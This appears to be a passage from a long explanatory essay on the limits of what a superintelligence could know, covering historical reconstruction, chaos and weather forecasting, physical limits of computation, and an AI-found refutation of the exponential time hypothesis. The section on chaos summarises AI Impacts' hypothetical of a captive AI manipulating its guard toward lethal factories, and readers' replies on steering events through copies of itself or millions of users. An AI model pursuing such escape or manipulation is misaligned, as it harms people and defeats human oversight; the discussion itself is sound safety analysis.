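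Fitting the records gets easier as records disappear. Turchin and Chernyakov write that recreating someone to satisfy the relatives becomes simpler if some of the relatives' expectations are lost. They admit that a parent wants her own child back and would not accept someone who only looks like her child. Kurzweil told NPR that the chatbot's answers resembled what he remembered his father would have said. That comparison tests whether the answers fit his memories, and it can't detect anything about his father that he never knew.

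For some purposes, a reconstruction of the past only has to be convincing. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that if advanced civilisations run huge numbers of "ancestor simulations", then most minds with experiences like ours are simulated. This argument depends on the number of simulated minds, so the simulated past has to convince the people inside it. Turchin and Chernyakov cite Bostrom's simulations as a way of "effectively resurrecting" people from the past, but his argument would work equally well if every inhabitant were invented. By contrast, a future AI that wanted to punish particular dead people, as in the thought experiment Roko's basilisk, would need to know who they were and what they did.

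### How much evidence do past events leave?

In a 1979 paper, David Lewis argued that events typically leave far more traces than anyone needs to infer them, which suggests that the past is easier to recover than all this implies. A stone dropped in a pond sends out ripples in every direction, and someone who sees only a small stretch of them can work out where the stone went in. Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination, because many separate bits of the present are each enough to determine the past event, while no small part of the present determines what will happen next.

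The philosopher Carol Cleland used the asymmetry in the early 2000s to defend historical science against the charge that it is inferior to experiment. A burglar who breaks a window would have to remove every splinter of glass, every footprint and every memory of the noise to hide what happened, but a detective needs only a few of these traces to work it out. Her best-known scientific example is the asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago. Geologists found grains of quartz deformed by a violent shock and a worldwide layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust. Independent traces are stronger evidence together because their likelihood ratios multiply. Four traces with a ratio of 5 each give a combined ratio of 5⁴ = 625.

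Adam Elga showed in 2000 that Lewis's version is too strong. If we very slightly rearranged the molecules of a freshly fried egg and its surroundings, then ran the laws of physics backwards, almost every such rearrangement would produce a history in which nobody ever cracked the egg. To rule out these histories, we have to assume that the universe began in a highly ordered state. That assumption is reasonable, and a superintelligence could make it too, but needing it means that the traces and the laws alone do not fix the past.

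Derek Turner raised a more practical objection in his 2007 book *Making Prehistory*. Scientists often know of processes that destroy Cleland's traces. Flesh rots, rock melts, and rivers carry sediment away. If the only traces that could decide between two accounts of the past have been destroyed, fieldwork can't settle the question, and nobody can rerun the past to produce new evidence. One of his examples was the colour of dinosaurs.

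Turner was wrong about what fossilisation destroys. In 2008 palaeontologists identified tiny pigment-bearing structures in a fossil feather, and by 2010 they had concluded that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail with ginger and white stripes. Other questions that now look hopeless could also become answerable, and a superintelligence would be much better than we are at finding overlooked evidence. But the colours were recoverable only because the pigment structures had lasted, and DNA is far more fragile. From the bones of extinct moa birds, researchers estimated in 2012 that at about 13 °C, half the intact copies of a stretch 242 letters long break every 521 years. Even at a steady −5 °C, they calculated, no two neighbouring letters would still be joined after about 6.8 million years. The last dinosaurs other than birds died nearly ten times as long ago.

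Adrian Currie is more hopeful. In *Rock, Bone, and Ruin* (2018), he accepts that traces decay but argues that historical scientists have much more than traces. They compare extinct species with living relatives, build models, run experiments on similar processes, and check whether separate pieces of the story fit together. In one of his cases, palaeontologists described a giant extinct platypus from a single tooth. They could estimate that it was about a metre long because they already knew much about other platypuses. Currie also argues that nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to be evidence, so it is usually premature to declare a question unanswerable.

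He makes a good case for the questions that historical scientists usually ask. A superintelligence could take the same methods much further, and might learn an enormous amount about how people lived in 1800. But comparison relies on what one case has in common with others. We can use it to infer what a platypus of that size probably ate, or what a woman of Anna's age and class probably believed. It is much harder to infer what Anna was thinking about on one particular afternoon, which a full reconstruction would have to include.

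### What AI has recovered lately

Recent work on ancient texts shows how much people can miss in evidence they already have. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a library in Herculaneum and turned its papyrus scrolls to charcoal. Howarth (2026), in *'Thought to be lost forever'*, calls the eruption "an act of preservation" as well as of destruction. Unrolling a scroll usually ruined it, so hundreds stayed unopened.

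To read a closed scroll, researchers scan it with X-rays, trace the rolled-up sheet through the scan and flatten it on a computer. The ink is hard to see because, like the papyrus, it is mostly carbon. Machine-learning programs detect it from slight differences in texture. According to the Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026), its researchers have read the scroll PHerc. 1667 from beginning to end without opening it. CNN's *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered* (2026) describes the scroll as "partially deciphered". Both can be true, since researchers can read a text through to the end with some words missing.

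A program that relied on knowledge of Greek might find Greek in noise. The programs that won the competition's 2023 grand prize avoided this by examining tiny patches of the scan, with no knowledge of letters or language. Agreement between entrants is another check. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) reports 25 submissions on a scroll that nobody had read since its excavation in the 1750s. Several picked out writing in exactly the same area, as expected if there is ink there, and one pair won $50,000 for readable text.

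Damaged inscriptions are a different problem, because the missing letters no longer exist. Ithaca, a neural network that Google DeepMind and a group of historians published in 2022, proposes Greek letters to fill the gaps. When the researchers tested it on letters they had hidden, it restored the text correctly 62 per cent of the time. Historians working alone managed 25 per cent, and historians using Ithaca reached 72 per cent. Aeneas, its successor for Latin, came out in 2025 and included the right answer in its top 20 suggestions 73 per cent of the time for gaps of up to ten letters.

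These networks work from the words that remain on the stone and from thousands of other inscriptions, so their reconstructions are only probable. They do well because so much ancient writing is formulaic. Any Latinist can complete the standard dedication to the spirits of the dead on a Roman tombstone that breaks off partway through it. But if the name of the person buried there is missing and no other record mentions it, Aeneas can only suggest names that were common at the time.

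## How far into the future could a superintelligence predict?

Future events have left no traces, so anyone predicting them has to calculate forwards from the present. Astronomers can give the time of a solar eclipse a century ahead to within a few minutes. But they can't say whether clouds will hide it, because errors in a weather forecast grow much faster than errors in the predicted positions of the Sun and Moon.

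### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small difference between two starting states grows exponentially until the two are no more alike than states picked at random. The fish pond that defeated one of the demon's apprentices is chaotic under the simpler of its two rules, r(next) = 4r(1 − r). Suppose two such ponds start one part in a thousand apart:

| Week | First pond | Second pond |
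| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

By the tenth week, one pond is nearly empty and the other is more than half full. A measurement too imprecise to distinguish the ponds at the start is therefore useless for predicting how full either will be that week.

Let δ₀ be the initial error and λ the rate at which errors grow, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. While the error is small, its size after a time t is roughly δ₀e^(λt). If a forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, it is useful for a time T at which δ₀e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives

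T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability* that T depends mostly on λ, because the logarithm changes slowly. If the tolerance is as large as the system's normal variation, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which forecasts are no better than the system's long-run averages.

Errors double every (ln 2)/λ, so making measurements a thousand times more precise lengthens T by (ln 1000)/λ, or about ten doubling times. In the pond, errors double every week on average, so an accuracy of one part in a thousand gives a horizon of about 10 weeks, one part in a million gives 20, and one part in a billion gives 30. If the pond holds a million fish, a forecaster who miscounts by one fish can predict the population for about 20 weeks.

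A more intelligent forecaster might design better instruments, combine their readings better and correct errors in the laws. These improvements make δ₀ smaller or prevent new errors. But λ is a property of the pond, so greater intelligence doesn't change it.

### Why the weather is worse than this

The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, a gust lasts for seconds, a thunderstorm for an hour or so and a large storm system for days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who had found chaos in a simple model of convection in 1963, argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest motions grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. An unnoticed gust upsets the forecast for a cloud within minutes, the error in the cloud upsets the forecast for a thunderstorm, and so on to larger systems. Each finer level of measurement therefore extends the forecast by less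 than the one before.

*Predictability in the large* gives a rule for an idealised turbulent fluid, in which the growth rate of an error is proportional to 1/δ². An error of size δ then grows at a speed of A/δ, where A is a constant, and the time it takes to grow from δ₀ to Δ is

T = (Δ² − δ₀²) / 2A.

As δ₀ shrinks towards zero, T approaches a maximum of Δ²/2A. If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerance, T is 99 per cent of that maximum. Making the measurements a thousand times more precise would then add less than one per cent of the maximum, whereas under the simpler formula it would add ten doubling times.

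Forecasts can also reach further ahead because errors grow more slowly at large scales. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows how to allow for this slower growth, which gives a longer and more realistic forecast time than the simple formula. Using the growth rate of errors in gusts, the simple formula would imply that nobody can forecast even tomorrow's weather.

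Lorenz's 1969 model treated the atmosphere as an idealised fluid. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) notes that the model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms, a criticism Lorenz later accepted. His argument explains how a finite limit on prediction could arise, but we need other evidence to establish where that limit lies.

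### How far ahead could anyone forecast the weather?

The two-week limit on weather forecasts goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later estimates are somewhat longer. According to a 2019 study, cutting initial errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations fine enough to include storm clouds, errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random errors and extends forecast skill to about 23 days.

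Vonich and Hakim challenged these figures with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past data. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that actually followed as closely as possible. Most adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in starting data. The adjustments cut the squared error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and never by less than 77 per cent. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts met the usual standard for useful skill for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the large-scale weather is probably at least this predictable.

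Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the outcome. Chaos also makes such a search easier, because tiny changes to the starting state lead to very different weather. The search may therefore have found adjustments that happened to cancel GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim ran the adjusted states through Huawei's Pangu-Weather model, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

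In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast to fit the known weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting state. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers cut the error on the tenth day by 71 per cent. So even if adjusting the starting state makes a forecast fit past weather closely, better measurements of that state might not have done the same.

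Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. The new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, down from 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, up from 14. Some of the correction therefore probably reflects the real atmosphere, though the two models may share faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result is evidence that the limit on weather prediction is longer.

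GraphCast also leaves out the gusts and clouds through which Lorenz's errors spread. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in Pangu-Weather, a set of four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With 24-hour steps, small errors grow slowly and the forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grow much faster, more as they do in physics-based models, and the forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Coarse data let a network learn the average effect of small, fast motions without picking up the errors that spread through them. This improves forecasts, but it also makes slow error growth in such a network poor evidence of slow error growth in the atmosphere.

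The same researchers trained a network to run the weather backwards. It was useful for up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching network that ran forwards. The usual equations for the atmosphere fail almost at once when run in reverse, because friction then magnifies errors instead of damping them.

Experts have also set limits too low. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's networks do it with about 40. The estimate was based on finding a past day almost identical to today, and the networks learn differently. But Lorenz's limit doesn't depend on the forecaster's method, and the best-supported figure for how far ahead a particular day's weather can be predicted is still two to three weeks.

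### Pinball and brains

In a 2023 investigation for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson argued that chaos limits what a superintelligence could predict. They reasoned that every measurement has finite precision and that chaos can magnify even atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects things people care about. Where that happens, no mind can predict well, and plans that depend on accurate predictions fail.

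In one kind of story about AI, a captive AI says something to its guard, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building lethal machines. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) dismisses such a plan as ridiculous because some link in the chain would be chaotic. The page acknowledges that the story comes from conversation and that AI Impacts hadn't found it in print.

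Their main worked example is a simplified pinball table, on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, follows two balls that approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved surface at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R. After they cross the gap L to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes

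5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres

after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the middle while the other missed it entirely.

Heninger claims that quantum mechanics rules out locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width, but that isn't true of something as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first disk. The limit would then be about 22 bounces, although heat would make the disks jitter and lower it. The mistake hardly weakens his argument, because precision ten million times better than an atom's width adds only ten bounces.

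The claims about people are more tentative. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in single neurons, small networks and sense organs. When researchers flashed a light at retinas, the response repeated every two flashes above 9 flashes a second and every four above 12. Above 15, it became chaotic. Recordings of whole brains during epileptic seizures also show chaos, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity shows chaos or noise.

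Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for any mind. If so, a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate, because it couldn't rehearse a conversation on an accurate simulation of the person. AI Impacts suggested comparing this idea with how well people can brainwash each other, but had not made the comparison itself.

Readers objected that people manipulate each other all the time without simulating anyone's neurons. Someone who sends a fraudulent email to a million people doesn't need to know which of them will pay. Chaos in the brain might prevent a superintelligence from controlling everything a particular person does, but it gives little protection against ordinary persuasion.

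### Steering instead of predicting

Many critics replied that an intelligent agent can act on a system as well as watch it. One reader commenting on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* complained that the calculation leaves out the player. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them. Heninger describes this himself and explains that the players are avoiding the chaotic part of the table. The reader thought Heninger had conceded the point, since players can get very high scores without being able to predict a thirteenth bounce.

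The reader's other example was the tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot, unstable gas with magnets. Its control systems are not very intelligent, but they respond fast enough to correct small disturbances before they grow. Fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can partly substitute for one another.

The same thing would work on Heninger's table. Suppose a player can nudge the ball with a magnet between bounces, and a camera locates it to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows to half a millimetre by the next bounce, but she then corrects it, so it never gets much larger. She only has to predict one bounce at a time, so she can keep the ball among the disks for as long as she likes without anything close to atomic precision. Heninger's claim that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well" is therefore false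 as a general rule.

But she can't look away for long. If the magnet fails, the error grows to 12.5 mm after three bounces and 62.5 mm after four, and she loses control of the ball. AI Impacts says control requires corrections that arrive faster than errors grow. By its estimate, controlling the weather would require daily interventions, and controlling a brain completely would require more than one per second, at places inside it that may be as small as atoms.

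Other agents are also trying to steer events. A reader of Heninger and Johnson pointed out that a controller with faster feedback can cancel a clever intervention without being clever. A thermostat, for example, compensates for an open window without information about who opened it. People also correct for disturbances to their plans, and they can make themselves harder to predict by deciding at random. The effect of a slight change in a guard's tone of voice would probably be lost among these corrections.

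The same reader saw that a superintelligence could get around this by setting up something that corrects itself. Someone who hires a good builder can be fairly sure of getting a house without being able to predict a single hammer blow, because the builder fixes whatever goes wrong. A superintelligence could likewise employ people, run copies of itself, or stay in contact with millions of users. The need for continued contact is a strong objection to plans that depend on one small intervention and a long chain of accidents, but a much weaker one to plans that someone keeps managing.

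### Averages and headroom

Long-run averages can be predictable even when details are not. Nobody can forecast the fish pond's density in week 1,000, but mathematicians can prove that it exceeds 0.9 in about one week out of five. Knowing the average is often enough. A casino makes money without predicting the next spin of a roulette wheel. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) applied this idea to weather by training a network to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere. Five to six weeks ahead, the network beat the leading physics-based system on several measures.

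Heninger and Johnson already accepted that averages can be predictable, but added that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably. It is also unclear how much a superintelligence would gain from predictable averages. For the pond, it would predict "one week in five", just as we do. It would have an advantage where patterns exist that people haven't found.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made planning impossible for a superintelligence, it would also make planning impossible for humans, who plan successfully all the time. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the order in the world. That would mean human science was almost finished, which few people believe.

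This is a good objection to the claim that chaos puts humans near the limit of possible prediction, but Heninger and Johnson don't claim that. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. Part of their evidence was that Swedish chief executives and members of parliament had lower cognitive abilities than doctors and lawyers. They concluded that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts found this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and extra intelligence helps somewhat even where there is chaos.

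Detailed weather forecasts now beat historical averages for about ten days ahead, and the limit is probably two to three weeks. A superintelligence with excellent instruments might therefore forecast up to about twice as far ahead as we do. Farmers and shipping companies would pay a great deal for that, but the superintelligence still couldn't tell them whether it will rain on a given day next summer. Nobody has comparable estimates of how far ahead politics or war could be predicted.

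### Machines that predict each other

Chaos limits prediction because measurements are imperfect. But the physicist David Wolpert proved in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* that even with perfect measurements, no computer can correctly predict everything about the world outside it before it happens.

The idea resembles the liar's paradox. Suppose two machines must each answer yes or no by noon. Someone asks machine A, "Will B answer yes?", and asks machine B, "Will A answer no?" If A answers yes and is right, then B answers yes, wrongly predicting that A will answer no. If A answers no and is right, then B answers no, wrongly predicting that A will answer yes. So at least one machine is wrong, however powerful they both are.

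The theorem holds for infinitely fast computers in a universe without chaos or quantum effects, even if someone gives the computer the correct answer beforehand. It doesn't depend on the order of events, so it also rules out infallible retrodiction, and Wolpert extends it to observation and control. However, it assumes that the universe could contain a second computer as powerful as the first. Laplace's demon could escape the theorem only if it were the only mind of its kind or watched from outside the universe. Wolpert later proved that, under certain conditions, a universe can contain at most one device that knows as much as any device could, a result he jokingly calls the "monotheism theorem".

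But a single wrong answer is enough to satisfy the original theorem. If each machine answers a million questions, and the pair above is the only one they can't both answer correctly, they could still get 1,999,999 out of two million right. The theorem sets no minimum error for forecasts of storms or elections, and a superintelligence could be right 99.9 per cent of the time without violating it. It also does little to rule out predicting people. A woman who is told what she will order for lunch can order something else, but the theorem doesn't prevent a superintelligence from predicting her order correctly if the prediction is sealed in an envelope until she has eaten.

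## Which limits of matter, energy and computation bind every mind?

Wolpert's theorem applies even to infinitely fast computers, but any real mind has to run on matter and energy. Physicists have calculated how much computing a given amount of either could support. No mind can exceed these limits, but they are so far above what present machines and brains can do that they rule out little.

### Light, heat and mass

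Nothing carries information faster than light, which travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. A message from Earth to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, so a superintelligence spread over both planets would work more like two minds that write to each other. The limit constrains a mind on a single planet much less. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal needs about 1.25 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time, so signals could cross a computer the size of a small country as quickly as they cross a brain.

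Energy sets another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0. Its entropy has fallen, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

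A data centre that draws one gigawatt holds roughly half a million AI chips, which together perform about 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second at 10⁻¹² joules each. If each operation erases a thousand bits, which is a rough guess, Landauer's minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, so the same work could in principle run on 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. The energy needed could be lower still, because Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, though nobody has built such a machine that competes with ordinary chips.

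Mass limits speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann divided the energy in a piece of matter by Planck's constant, h, and got a maximum of

mc²/h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second

for one kilogram. Seth Lloyd's 2000 paper on the ultimate limits of computation used a later theorem, by which a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states a second. For one kilogram this gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd's imaginary computer fits in a litre and stores about 10³¹ bits. To reach full speed it would have to turn all its mass into radiation at about 600 million degrees, and he compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

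The Bekenstein bound, which earlier gave the number of possible people, limits storage. An object of mass m and radius R can hold at most

2πcRm / (ħ ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π. Here is how a brain and the data centre compare with their limits:

| | Brain | Data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 1.4 kg | 10,000 tonnes |
| Power | 20 W | 1 GW |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ |
| Most bits it could erase per second (Landauer) | 7 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
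| Most bits it could process per second (Bremermann) | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Memory in bits | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Most bits it could store (Bekenstein) | 2.5 × 10⁴² | 2.6 × 10⁵² |

Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 and thought that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably match the brain. But an error of a factor of 100 in either direction hardly matters when the limit is 35 orders of magnitude higher.

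The computer scientist Toby Walsh cited fundamental limits as one reason runaway machine intelligence may never happen. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that such limits may be too far off to matter in practice, and the table supports his view.

The limits do rule out tasks in which each small addition doubles the work. A 256-bit encryption key has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. A computer at room temperature that erased one bit for each key would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules to try them all, and the Sun will emit only about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime. But this doesn't rule out a cleverer attack that skips most of the keys, and we can't determine from physics whether one exists.

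### What no program can do

Some limits would hold even with infinite energy. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Alan Turing proved a related result in 1936, that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

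Suppose someone had such a program, H. She could write another program, D, which takes the code of any program, uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite of the prediction. She then runs D on its own code. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D will run for ever, D stops. H is wrong either way, much like one of Wolpert's two machines.

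Neither humans nor a superintelligence could write a program that correctly determines, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But hardly anyone needs an answer for every possible program. Software engineers have tools that prove that particular programs stop, and we can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour.

Turing machines are simple idealised computers, and it can be hard to tell whether even a small one will ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled which of the roughly 17 trillion two-symbol machines with five internal states ever stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Researchers have also designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If there is none, the machine runs for ever, but those axioms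 can't prove that it does. Yampolskiy points out that a mind needn't solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that plenty of solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty.

### Hard problems and good enough answers

Many problems are solvable in principle but seem to take far too long. In the problem called 3-SAT, there are n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for up to three switches, and at least one of them must be in its named position. A rule might require that switch 4 is off or switch 9 is on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2ⁿ settings to try.

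Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most experts think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP.

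If each extra switch doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more switches. Some people have argued from this that a superintelligence would face the same limits as we do and so couldn't be much more capable. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the complexity theorems concern exact answers to the worst cases as problems grow without limit. A mind can often settle for an approximate answer, exploit patterns in the cases that actually arise, buy more hardware, or replace the problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. He added that small advantages can compound, so that a chess player who chooses slightly better moves than her opponent wins nearly every game.

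The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places, supports Gwern's reply. It is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route is shorter. For a map of 1.9 million towns and villages, the best known route is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

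Approximation doesn't always work so well. If every rule in a 3-SAT problem mentions three different switches, setting the switches at random obeys seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than that, even when some setting obeys every rule. An adversary can also choose a hard case, as cipher designers try to do. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that apart from codebreaking, we are running out of practical problems that would still require P = NP.

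Yampolskiy agrees with Walsh that quantum computers would avoid most limits of this kind. That is too optimistic, because the best general quantum method for searching 2ⁿ possibilities still takes an exponential number of steps, about 2^(n/2).

### How AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, 3-SAT might take much less than exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The best known algorithms take about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is 2^(0.39n). If ETH is true, researchers might lower the 0.39 but could never bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A stronger version, the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), covers rules that mention more switches and implies that the time needed approaches the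 full 2ⁿ as the rules get longer.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted both. The model's algorithm counts all the settings that obey the rules, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. Apart from a factor that is only a power of the input's size, it takes

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The O stands for multiplication by some constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. The next day Anthropic posted a refutation of its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies had their proofs checked by computer in the language Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month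 later.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea behind the algorithm. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches in two groups of 50, and no rule involves both groups. We can then count the settings that obey the rules in each group and multiply the two counts, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split like this, so the algorithm changes the rules until the puzzle splits, then works back to the original.

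The example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but the puzzle doesn't split because the rules share switch 2. In the second rule, a blend controlled by a dial, T, then replaces switch 2. The blend is (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. Each rule scores 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, with a simple formula for values in between. Multiplying the two scores for each setting and adding up the results for all eight gives 5 − 2T.

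At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits and the total is easy to find as 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so following the line back to T = 0, where the original rules apply, gives 3 + 2 = 5, the right answer. In larger puzzles the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm needs several points on it and the rates of change there. The best bound in OpenAI's paper comes from a different method, described in an appendix.

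The algorithm is useless in practice. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant were 2, the bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10³² switches. If it were 3, the puzzles would need more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the appendix's version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, a number with almost 40,000 digits.

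### What fell and what stands

Computer scientists had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several. One is to find the largest group of people at a party who all know each other. If ETH had been true, this would have taken exponential time in the number of guests. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation gives a subexponential algorithm for finding the largest group of mutual strangers, which is the same problem with friends and strangers swapped. Other consequences have lost their support but may still be true. For example, SETH implied that finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list can't be done much faster than by comparing every pair.

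P versus NP is still open. The travelling salesman problem is no easier than before, because translating it into 3-SAT takes too many switches. Most of the old results also survive in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for any c below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithm doesn't come close to that speed. One surviving result concerns the problem of visiting every junction on a flat road map exactly once and returning to the start. ETH implied that no algorithm could solve it in 2^(n^0.49) steps, and the 1990 conjecture implies the same. Brunner and colleagues contrast the survival of such results with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

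The 1990 conjecture could also turn out to be false. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes Bill Gasarch's notes from two years earlier on why he believed ETH and two other conjectures about the speed of algorithms. His reasons were that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, and that it was his opinion. AI refuted all three conjectures within about a month. He took some comfort that AI had proved a fourth favourite, the unique games conjecture.

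Years of failure to find a faster algorithm are some evidence that none exists. But people would also have failed if the algorithm was too intricate, or too slow at practical sizes to be worth looking for, so the evidence is weaker than it seems. One of Gasarch's three conjectures was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The new algorithm takes n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 per cent, even ignoring constant factors.

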